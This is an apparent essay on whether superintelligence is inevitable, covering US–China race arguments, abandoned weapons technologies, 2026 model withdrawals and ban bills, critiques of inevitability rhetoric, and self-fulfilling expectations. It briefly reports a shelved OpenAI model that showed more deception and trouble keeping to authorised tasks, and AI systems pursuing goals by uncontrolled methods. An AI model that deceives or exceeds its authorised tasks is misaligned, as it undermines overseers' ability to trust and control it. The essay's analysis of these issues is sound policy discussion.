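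Such a project would probably not stand out. AI companies sell each new model to help pay for the next, so the same data centre might train an office assistant this year and a superintelligence a few years later. Inspectors could still count chips and measure how much computing power goes into each model. That would work as long as superintelligence requires a great many chips, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. If so, a treaty based on chips could delay superintelligence but would need replacing before then.

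They are more hopeful about sharing safety research, which does not require trust. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A country that learned how to control superintelligence would have the same reason to tell its rivals how.

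### Whether China is racing

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has long worried about the consequences of assuming that at least two competitors are trying to win an AI race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In later work that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of China's race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

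One of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, focuses on getting industries to use AI and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

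The story has also been useful to the people telling it. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

This evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China is certainly racing, but it doesn't prove that China will stay out of a race. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. And as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, Beijing makes policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules. A government that meant to race secretly might publish the same plans.

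If ÓhÉigeartaigh is broadly right, most of the racing today is between American companies. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as one that mainly US-based companies are running "against each other". The American government has authority over American companies, whereas no government has authority over both the United States and China. If an American law bound all of these companies, none would have to fear that its domestic rivals would carry on if it stopped.

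Talk of a race might also start one. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is racing for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the game above, in which China has more reason to race when American restraint looks less likely.

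Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes an essay in which Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, recommends the space race as a better model. The Americans and Soviets competed fiercely to reach the moon, yet in 1967 they signed a treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. The comparison is imperfect, because losing the race to the moon did not put the Soviet Union at America's mercy, as losing a race to superintelligence might.

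### Technologies that countries gave up

The best evidence against the argument would be a long record of rivals refusing powerful technologies. Maas describes many possible examples in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal blog Verfassungsblog.

Nuclear weapons provide the largest group of examples. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Countries can forgo a decisive weapon that others possess, though many of those that gave up their programmes had a powerful ally's protection. But the bomb still existed, and superintelligence would likewise need only one builder. It could be inevitable even if every other country refused to build it.

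Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive "death dust", are a closer match. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all pursued them and then gave them up, although negotiators failed to agree on a treaty against them. But all three had nuclear bombs, which were far more destructive. The founders of Mechanize would say that a technology with such a good substitute is easy to refuse.

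Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the timing raises some doubt about this. From 1967 American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The flights stopped in 1972, after newspapers exposed them, and the treaty banning such methods followed in 1977. Publicity may have done more than the treaty to end the flights, and the military value of the extra rain was uncertain in any case.

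Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, proposed the Soviet computer network OGAS in the early 1960s to manage the whole planned economy. Ministries fought over who would control it, and the leadership declined to fund the full version in 1970. So a superpower can fail to build an important technology even while its main rival is building something similar. But nobody in Moscow was holding back out of caution. The internet spread from the United States anyway, and the Soviet Union fell further behind in computing, much as Dafoe's theory predicts.

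One of Maas's lesser-known examples shows how long restraint can last without an agreement. The United States worked on a cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet, which could have flown enormous distances while trailing radioactive exhaust. The engine worked on the ground, but the government cancelled the project in 1964. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A believer in inevitability can point out that a rival did eventually pursue the weapon, but a critic would give more weight to the 54 years between the cancellation and Putin's announcement.

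Sceptics object that most of these technologies were impractical, unprofitable or unnecessary, as they do with the ancient cases of delay. Maas agrees about some of them, but warns that people easily conclude an abandoned project could never have worked. In a few cases, Maas finds that governments held back because of danger, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure.

Even so, Maas does not think these cases provide a reliable plan for AI. Countries have found it easier to give up a technology when it took a long time to develop, its reward was uncertain, and it produced nothing to sell along the way. It also helped when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that these conditions were weak or absent for AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that have made international bans possible.

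Money is the biggest difference between superintelligence and the weapons in Maas's essay. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was never built, but it also had no consumer market. AI companies earn billions of dollars from each step towards superintelligence, and none of the weapons in the essay had customers like that. Public dislike is the condition that has changed most since 2022, now that polls find majorities in favour of holding superintelligence back.

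### Halts and proposals since 2025

Two events in 2026 test the argument more directly than ramjets and death dust do. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

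This is evidence that governments can pause at least the release of models. A government used powers it already had to take a leading company's best models off the market, and it got a competitor to hold back as well, which neither company could have arranged alone. But the withdrawal lasted only nineteen days, and taking a model away from customers does not stop a company from training the next one.

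OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A strict believer in the race would not expect a company to hold back a new model while competing with Anthropic and Google for customers. The delay did OpenAI little harm, however, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The tests affected which model OpenAI sold and when, but it kept developing more capable ones.

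Plans to stop the development of superintelligence itself are still only proposals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on development until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is not binding and does not explain how to enforce the ban.

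The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit organisation that Yudkowsky founded and Soares runs, has drafted an international agreement to fill that gap. The United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, track advanced chips and ban research that would bring superintelligence closer. The draft relies on verification because its authors assume the members will not trust one another. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

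Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

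An American law would restrain the companies doing most of the racing, but it could not bind China. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had already objected that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, whether that happens depends on whether China fears an uncontrolled superintelligence more than it wants to overtake the United States. Congress could reduce the risk by writing a law that takes effect only once China has adopted a matching one that inspectors can check. Katzke and Futerman describe such conditional promises as one way out of a trust dilemma, though they doubt that a promise alone would be enough when a country's survival is at stake.

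## How talk of inevitability takes decisions out of politics

Critics of the inevitability claim argue that people who speak of superintelligence as destiny, whether they look forward to it or dread it, make a series of decisions look like facts. A bill to ban superintelligence can then fail because most people never think of the matter as something they could vote on. This worries the critics more than the possibility that the bill's opponents win the argument.

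O'Sullivan gives one of the fullest versions of the criticism. He writes that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". He briefly describes several ways this might happen, some much better supported than others.

These critiques are easiest to judge against a particular text. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI that could outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields. It is a hard test for the critiques because Amodei hedges a lot. He says that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he expects, and he wants some government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning of damage to civilisation.

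### Who is missing from the sentence

Amodei writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and that it is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He doesn't say who will hand it over. Anthropic is one of the few companies that could, and people there decide whether to train each more powerful model. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that powerful AI can "almost be said to emerge spontaneously" from the right data and computing power, though people have to buy the chips, collect the data and start the training.

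Sam Altman went further in June 2025, writing in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing can return from inside a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor implies that turning back has become physically impossible. His next sentence describes "humanity" as close to building superintelligence, although most people are not building it. OpenAI was more accurate in its September 2026 report, which said that people at the company decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

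Talk of inevitability sometimes leaves out what people did in the past. In remarks quoted by The Intercept, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, credits advances in technology with freeing much of humanity from the struggle for subsistence, and he expects superintelligence "to accelerate this trend even more". Machines made shorter working hours possible, but workers got them largely through unions, strikes and laws on the length of the working day. Someone who forgets this might expect superintelligence to bring leisure by itself, and see no need to decide who gets the proceeds.

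A sentence can leave out who is acting without hiding who is responsible. Readers of the headline "Taxes are going up" still know to blame the legislature. The omission does harm when readers can't easily work out who is responsible, or when the writer goes on to treat the result as fixed, as Altman clearly does with his event horizon metaphor.

Amodei is harder to classify, because he calls the idea that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Critics say the same about the idea that powerful AI itself is inevitable. To be consistent, Amodei has to explain why people can prevent the catastrophe but cannot choose not to build powerful AI.

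### Asking only how to make it safe

Amodei asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" were to "materialize somewhere in the world" in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. His list includes hostile intentions, terrorists who use the geniuses' skills, a dictator or company that uses the geniuses to seize power, and mass unemployment.

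These are sensible worries about a country that already exists, but the thought experiment starts after the government has had its chance to decide whether to allow one. An adviser who learned in 2026 that a few companies were planning to found such a country would first ask whether the government should let them.

O'Sullivan sees the same shift in the word "alignment". He argues that treating the alignment of AI with human intentions as the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical. An article in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, takes the technical problem seriously but also raises the question "aligned with whom?" Engineers could succeed in making a system obey a dictator perfectly, which would be a disaster for nearly everyone else. Even with a complete technical solution, people would still have to decide whose instructions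 the system should follow.

But working on safety does not commit anyone to going ahead. An engineer can design better brakes and still campaign for a lower speed limit. Amodei does consider stopping, but calls it "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democratic countries stopped. This is the argument about rivals, and it depends on uncertain facts about China's intentions and about inspections. Critics of Amodei's vocabulary usually don't acknowledge that he gives a reason for treating the decision as closed, and they have to answer that reason as well as object to his wording.

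Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears AI more than Amodei does, makes a better objection in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He points out that Amodei doesn't discuss preparing to slow down later if the danger turns out to be worse than expected. A government could start counting chips and training inspectors now without stopping AI development. People overlook options like this when the only choices they are given are a complete halt and carrying on.

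### Who counts as qualified to judge

If the main problem is technical, people with technical knowledge seem the right ones to solve it. Amodei writes that "people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of AI behaviour turn out wrong.

He is criticising theorists who think they can prove that AI will seek power, and he may well be right on this narrow point. Engineers who train models every day have seen many plausible predictions fail. But they can't learn from that experience how much danger other people should have to accept. A structural engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to burst, but the people who live below it are entitled to a say in whether the risk is acceptable. O'Sullivan similarly argues that citizens don't need to understand backpropagation, the method that adjusts a neural network during training, to decide whether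 the police should use software that predicts crime.

Separating facts from values in this way is hard because voters need an estimate of the risk before they can decide whether to accept it, and the people best able to provide one often work for AI companies. Experts also disagree, and some, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

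What happens while the experts disagree also matters a great deal. Harlan Stewart, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as if the danger might be severe until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

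The first statement is about how Anthropic should behave, and the second is mostly about what governments should impose on everybody, including people who doubt the risks and might be right. Someone can reasonably hold themselves to a stricter standard than they would write into law, so the two statements are not quite opposites. But the second rule lets development continue until the evidence arrives, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Which side has to prove its case is a political decision with large consequences, and experience in training models can't settle it.

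### Deadlines that companies set

Amodei says that from inside Anthropic he can feel "the clock ticking down", and his essay ends with "We have no time to lose." O'Sullivan thinks such urgency makes public deliberation look like a luxury. Companies tell legislators that a slower rival will be less careful, and by that argument caution is riskier than speed.

Amodei expects powerful AI soon mainly because AI systems have improved steadily for a decade as companies added computing power and training. He thinks progress may be faster still, because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and speeds up work on the next generation of models. Part of the urgency therefore comes from the pace of Anthropic's own research, over which the company has some control.

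Urgency doesn't favour any particular policy. In Arc magazine, Soares compares humanity to passengers in a car heading for a cliff, who would tell the driver to stop rather than discuss the risks of gravity. His case for stopping gets stronger the closer the cliff is. Amodei sees the same danger but concludes that people should proceed very carefully.

Democracies can also decide things faster than people suggest when they call democratic debate a luxury. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 became law six days after ministers introduced it, with very little scrutiny. Ireland took eighteen months to change its constitution on abortion, from a citizens' assembly's first discussion in November 2016 to the popular vote in May 2018. If superintelligence is three years away, there is time for something like the Irish process. Six months would leave time only for something like the British one, in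 which a parliament would still make the decision.

Amodei does use urgency to ask for more public attention. He wants citizens and policymakers to treat AI as more important than almost anything else in the news. But he wants the rules they make to be as simple and "surgical" as possible until the evidence of danger is stronger.

### Harms that already exist

Amodei complains that many American policymakers deny that AI has any risks, when they are not distracted by "the usual tired old hot-button issues". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* interprets those issues as including data centres' use of water and electricity, and predicts that the phrase will alienate environmental campaigners. Whether to supply a data centre with water is a real choice for a town, but comparing it with the survival of humanity can easily make it look petty.

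O'Sullivan lists many such choices. Handheld devices direct warehouse workers' movements and monitor their breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch recordings of extreme violence so that AI systems can learn to filter out such material. He thinks people lose interest in reforming workplaces when they hear that work will soon be obsolete, and that companies excuse their current energy use by promising that AGI will solve climate change.

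A benefit that may never arrive is a bad excuse for neglecting what is owed to people now. It is less clear that concern about the future crowds out protection in the present. O'Sullivan's evidence is that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order put its strictest duties on the largest models, that Britain's AI taskforce focused on extreme risks, and that the European Union's AI Act has a section on the risks of general-purpose models. But President Trump had revoked Biden's order almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared, and the European law also regulates present harms. Labour inspectors and AI safety researchers mostly work for different agencies with different budgets. Experiments on readers have so far found little sign of the distraction O'Sullivan fears.

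Some critics mistakenly treat all concern about future systems as a diversion. O'Sullivan writes of "imaginary future minds" and "non-existent AGI", phrases that are now outdated. Common Dreams describes AI systems that pursued the goals people had given them by methods their creators did not anticipate or control. OpenAI shelved a finished model in 2026 partly because it was deceptive. Loss of control is now partly a problem with existing products, and the same regulators could address both this problem and the treatment of warehouse workers.

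Bernie Sanders sees no conflict between worrying about AI's more immediate harms and worrying about the loss of human control. According to another article in Common Dreams, he held a symposium in April 2026 where he described threats to jobs, lonely young people's reliance on chatbots, mass surveillance and a flood of false information, and said that losing human control would be worse than any of these. He later introduced a bill against superintelligence, so taking the distant danger seriously did not lead him away from politics.

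### Sleepwalkers and non-decisions

The political theorist Langdon Winner asked why people accept enormous technological changes with so little debate. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he described "technological somnambulism", in which people willingly sleepwalk through the remaking of their own conditions of life. According to a review in boundary 2 online, the book is more about the type of society people are making than the types of technology.

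Winner compared technology with legislation. Once a city has been rebuilt around cars, a resident without one may struggle to get to work or buy food. No law requires anyone to own a car, but residents live under something very like such a law, and most never had a chance to vote on it.

Winner was not a determinist. Lecture notes from the College of Charleston, *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, summarise his two objections: determinism claims too much, and it makes people passive by overlooking the real choices that arise as a technology spreads. But he did think a society could drift into a state where technical requirements mattered more than who held office. As The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* explains, his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology* replaced the usual question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" He later applied his criticism directly to transhumanists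 in *Resistance Is Futile* (Winner, 2004), which takes its title from the catchphrase of the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who forcibly merge other species with their machines.

Some people sleepwalk into AI without noticing that there is a choice, while fatalists notice the choice but think that making it is pointless. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that in 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development. Public interest then faded as people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. That sounds like sleepwalking, whereas Altman's talk of an event horizon encourages fatalism.

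Taylor Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, describes determinism as a habit of thought that makes some options seem impossible before anyone has proposed them. Political scientists call the result non-decision-making. If legislators believe that nobody can stop a technology, the question of restricting it never reaches the agenda, so they never vote on it and nobody has to defend leaving it off.

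His example is American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, officials and companies used the new word "agribusiness" to present large, centralised, industrial farms as the next stage of progress. Farm policy then shifted towards subsidies for corporations, and large farms came to dominate, as the word had implied. People who now want smaller farms with fewer chemicals have to argue against what looks like the natural course of history.

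Dotson calls this a vicious circle. People believe that technology drives society, so governments concentrate on helping citizens adapt. Technology then does drive society, because nobody is steering it, which appears to confirm the belief. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on this point. Technology may not drive history, they wrote, but "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences".

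The theory is hard to test because a non-decision leaves no record. Critics could say of almost any policy they would have liked that a mentality kept it off the agenda. To show that this happened, they need an option that was practical, had serious supporters and disappeared without a hearing. Smaller farms are probably an example. A pause in AI development had 30,000 supporters but got plenty of publicity, so its failure looks more like an ordinary political defeat.

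Dotson also describes a way of avoiding political control that does not rely on claims of inevitability. Supporters of "permissionless innovation", a phrase he traces to the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, want governments to allow new technologies by default and deal with problems later. They can accept that society could choose otherwise. A legislature that followed this principle would leave developers of superintelligence alone even if nobody called the technology inevitable.

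The sociologist David Hess agreed with much of this but thought that it overstated the influence of ideas. *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (Hess, 2015) argues that permissionless innovation belongs to a wider free-market ideology, which spread because corporations and conservative donors paid for think tanks and public relations. American politicians also have to win over wealthy donors before they can win over voters. Hess warned that scholars who study only mentalities risk a "theory somnambulism" of their own. Dotson had acknowledged that other causes matter, so they disagree largely about where reformers should put their effort. Dotson wants better stories about how people can steer technology, while Hess wants coalitions strong enough to defeat an industry.

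### Changing people instead of society

Nicolas Le Dévédec, a sociologist at HEC Montréal, thinks transhumanism depoliticises in another way. In an article that Stuff (2025) republished from The Conversation, he argues that transhumanists treat human beings as defective and society as given, and then propose to alter the human beings.

Le Dévédec says that some proposals for human enhancement turn a question about how to organise society into one about how to redesign its members. Elon Musk, for example, justified his brain-implant company Neuralink by saying that people need to keep up with AI. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson respond to the threat of violence by defending drugs and other biomedical treatments that might improve people's morals. Other writers have suggested tackling climate change by making people smaller or intolerant to meat.

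Hans Moravec wrote that if the entire species decided to reject progress "by some miraculous consensus", the result would almost certainly be its extinction. He rules out refusal both by calling agreement miraculous and by predicting that it would be fatal. The word "progress" also obscures the choice of which technologies to reject, since humanity could turn down superintelligence and keep vaccines, telescopes and asteroid defences.

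Le Dévédec contrasts this with the Enlightenment, when many writers hoped to improve human beings through better laws and institutions. The contrast is fair but not as sharp as he makes it. Thomas quotes Condorcet, one of the most political of those writers, asking whether it would be absurd to expect unlimited improvement in the human race. Condorcet looked forward to both equality between nations and much longer lives. Technoprogressives such as Hughes still want both, so changing people does not have to replace changing society, just as a city can vaccinate its residents and also clean up its water.

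Thomas gives a fuller account of why the two so often diverge. He argues that transhumanists tend to treat life as an engineering problem and to prefer measurable goals, such as lifespan. They also expect technology to change everything so radically that today's social conditions will no longer matter. He thinks this outlook mirrors the tendency under capitalism to judge things by their usefulness.

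The libertarian wing also emphasizes individual choice, which can hide a collective decision. Suppose half the surgeons in a hospital get implants that let them operate for twenty hours without rest. The others can still refuse, but the hospital may soon set its shifts by what the surgeons with implants can do. Whether employers may do this is a matter for labour law, and no individual surgeon can settle it by accepting or declining an implant.

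Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the word "superhuman" lowers people's opinion of their own judgement, whether the speaker is excited about AI or afraid of it. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts asking Yoshua Bengio at a conference how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could count as superhuman just for solving problems faster. She agreed with Bengio that governments urgently need to control AI, but said people can argue for that without calling it superhuman.

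Vallor's claim that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system is much harder to maintain now that AI systems prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Bengio's warning also never depended on machines having feelings, since a system could outmanoeuvre people without any inner life. Vallor's point about judgement still holds, because skill at mathematics gives nobody the right to govern. Voters would not hand a country over to its best mathematician, and they have no better reason to hand it over to a machine that is even better at mathematics.

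### The idea, the firms or capitalism

The critics disagree about what drives the push to build AGI. Émile Torres puts much of the blame on the idea that superintelligent digital beings should replace biological humans. In an interview with Jacobin (2025), Torres argues that many Silicon Valley leaders want this to happen, which helps explain why they are so determined to build AGI. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, cites a post from October in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity, though a single joking sentence is weak evidence of what he wants.

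In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) also accuses AI companies of professing respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. This argument doesn't depend on what the leaders believe. Altman once sympathised with the complaint, saying in a remark Torres quotes that if he weren't involved himself he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

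A company could answer that its customers choose its products and that elected governments allow its research. Customers' choices are weak evidence of consent, because someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter has not agreed to the risks of a future superintelligence, and people who never use AI would share those risks. Government permission is stronger evidence, because legislatures can forbid the work. But it amounts to public consent only if voters know that there is a decision to make, which people who call superintelligence inevitable deny.

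The political theorist Jodi Dean thinks the claim that AI is inevitable is mostly a cover for power. In *The inevitability fetish*, she separates three messages that AI companies run together: people can't stop AI, they shouldn't stop it, and they should build and adopt it as fast as possible. The first does not imply the other two. Death is inevitable, but doctors still postpone it, and it would be monstrous to conclude that it should come as soon as possible. Dean argues that when the owners of AI companies call AI inevitable, they mean that they can build it and intend to. She criticises people on the left who accept that AI is inevitable and ask only for a basic income and an AI assistant of their own.

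A reader replied to Dean that billionaires are not the only people involved. Volunteers develop and share AI models that run on ordinary computers, and a single programmer created OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. This is a good objection to any theory that a few rich men could stop AI development by changing their minds. It applies less to superintelligence while training the most capable models requires enormous data centres.

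The motives behind a claim also don't settle whether it is true. O'Sullivan says the fundamental issue is who benefits from making people believe that AGI is coming, not whether it is. But a company that makes flood barriers profits from forecasts of rising seas, and the seas are rising. Knowing who benefits can explain why a claim is repeated so often on weak evidence, but finding out whether the evidence is weak requires examining it.

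Le Dévédec and Thomas look beyond particular companies to capitalism, and some people who fear AI agree with them. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, whose author once doubted AI's power and is now deeply worried about it, describes the technology as less frightening than its developers' belief in free markets and national rivalry. But capitalism cannot be the whole explanation, because Marxists also believed in an inevitable technological future, and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons without a capitalist economy.

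OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a useful test of these explanations. The company's non-profit board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. It had the legal power to do so and a mission to benefit humanity. But employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered to hire them and Altman. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him resigned.

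Many employees may have sincerely believed that the mission needed Altman, so O'Sullivan's conclusion that the affair was about profit and had nothing to do with saving humanity is too simple. The board's members did not regard Altman's leadership as inevitable, yet they still failed. They lacked allies who could match Microsoft's money and the staff's threat to leave. The outcome fits Hess's account best, as it suggests that rejecting the inevitability claim achieves little unless people also have institutions that can withstand the pressure.

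### Warnings that led to politics

Talk of superintelligence does not always close down debate. Yudkowsky and Soares are among those who fear it most, and they still treat it as a political choice. Arc reports that they put the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent and above 95 per cent respectively, which is why they want a worldwide ban. They are still transhumanists who think safe superintelligence would be desirable one day, perhaps after people have made themselves more intelligent, but they deny that anyone has to build it now.

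O'Sullivan tends to treat such people as part of the same system as the companies, because both keep superintelligence in the news. This overlooks that they want opposite things from governments. The claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence takes the decision out of politics, but a warning without that claim can send people straight to their legislators.

A government can still use the threat of catastrophe to justify bypassing the public. If it believed extinction was near, it might hand emergency powers to a small committee of experts and keep its reasons secret. A ban imposed this way would stop the companies without giving citizens any more say than they have now.

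By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond experts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that President Trump, facing public discontent before the midterm elections, had accepted some regulation by March. His plan gestured towards child safety and protecting communities from higher electricity prices, but its goal was still American dominance. It also encouraged rapid data centre construction and sought to override state AI laws.

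The plan suggests a weaker version of the critics' thesis, in which politicians argue about AI's side effects but not its direction. Even this version has exceptions, since the proposals in Congress to ban superintelligence are about AI's direction. Those proposals are part of politics even though none has become law.

In May, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told graduates at the University of Arizona that they would shape the future of AI, and they booed him. The column *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* (2026) attributes their anger to technology executives having asked people to welcome a change that was happening "without our consent or participation". Schmidt had not told the graduates where they could take part in decisions about AI.

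## How expectations attract money and shape policy

Claims that superintelligence is inevitable can attract investment, even though they may discourage voters. Someone who believes it is coming has a reason to invest in it, and the money makes it more likely to arrive. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described beliefs like this as self-fulfilling prophecies. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings.

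The claim that superintelligence is inevitable could therefore be false when people first make it and become closer to true as others act on it. But an outcome that depends on people's belief in it is not inevitable in the ordinary sense, because they might stop believing.

### From promise to obligation

Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Harro van Lente and other scholars call the study of such effects the "sociology of expectations". Van Lente traced how a promise about a technology turns into an obligation. Researchers first say that the technology could do something valuable. If funders accept this, they set money aside and put the technology on their agenda. Rivals then need a reason not to work on it, and the researchers who made the promise have to deliver. After a few years, people in the field treat the original possibility as a requirement.

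Borup and his colleagues also noted that people further from the research tend to be more certain of a technology's promise. Researchers know which experiments failed, while investors and ministers mostly hear about the promise. AI fits this pattern badly, since some of the most confident forecasts come from the people who run the laboratories and raise the money.

Warnings can attract money too. Technology and Society gives the example of the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and Leo Szilard mostly wrote. It told President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly achievable soon, and pointed to German interest in uranium. Fear that Germany would build a bomb first helped lead the United States to build one, though Germany never made a sustained effort of its own. The letter's direct effect is often exaggerated. The government's first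 grant for the research was $6,000, and a British report in 1941 probably did more to persuade American officials.

*The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) describes a more literal way for stories about AI to come true. Companies train language models on human writing, including stories about AI, and Finn argues that these stories shape how the models behave. Anthropic has trained some models on invented stories about AI assistants that give sound advice. Training on such stories might affect what kind of AI people build, but it doesn't affect whether they build it.

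### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law is the usual example of an expectation that led people to organise the work needed to fulfil it. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. He was describing what manufacturers had done and guessing that they would continue, and manufacturers then used his guess as a schedule.

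Chipmakers needed a shared timetable because no company makes a chip alone. Each new generation requires new lithography machines, chemicals and design software, which different suppliers take years to develop. A supplier that finishes early earns little until the others are ready. From 1992, the American semiconductor industry's trade association brought engineers together to write roadmaps, which listed what each part of the process had to achieve by which year, up to fifteen years ahead. In later editions, the engineers marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, to show where research was most urgent.

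The roadmap also gave companies a date to beat. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with features 0.18 micrometres wide for 2001, and manufacturers were selling them by 1999.

Moore's law held partly because people expected it to, although the industry also had to spend far more on research to keep up. But expectations could not overcome physical limits. The industry also expected processor speeds to keep rising, and Intel thought the design behind its Pentium 4, launched in 2000, would eventually reach 10 gigahertz. The chips produced too much heat, and in 2004 Intel cancelled a version that would have run at 4 gigahertz.

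AI companies also publish target dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and suppliers and rivals can plan around that date, much as chip companies planned around the roadmap. The comparison is loose because engineers can measure the width of a transistor but have no agreed way to measure how close a machine is to superintelligence.

### When belief decides the result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that many investors are deciding whether to back a new technology. If s is the share who join, the technology succeeds with probability

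0.1 + 0.6s

Each investor who joins pays 40 and gets back 100 if the technology succeeds, so joining is profitable on average only when the chance of success is above 0.4. That chance is 0.1 plus 0.6 times the share of investors who join, so it exceeds 0.4 when more than half of them join.

If the investors expect 70 per cent to join, they estimate the chance of success at 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52. Joining looks worthwhile, so all of them join and the chance rises to 0.7. If they expect only 30 per cent to join, they estimate the chance at 0.28, so nobody joins and it is 0.1. The technology and the amount of money the investors have are the same in both cases.

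A respected forecaster who raised the expected share from 49 to 51 per cent could therefore increase the technology's chance of success from 10 to 70 per cent.

Expectations matter this much only for some technologies. The table adds one that is harder to develop and one that is easier, with the same break-even chance of 0.4.

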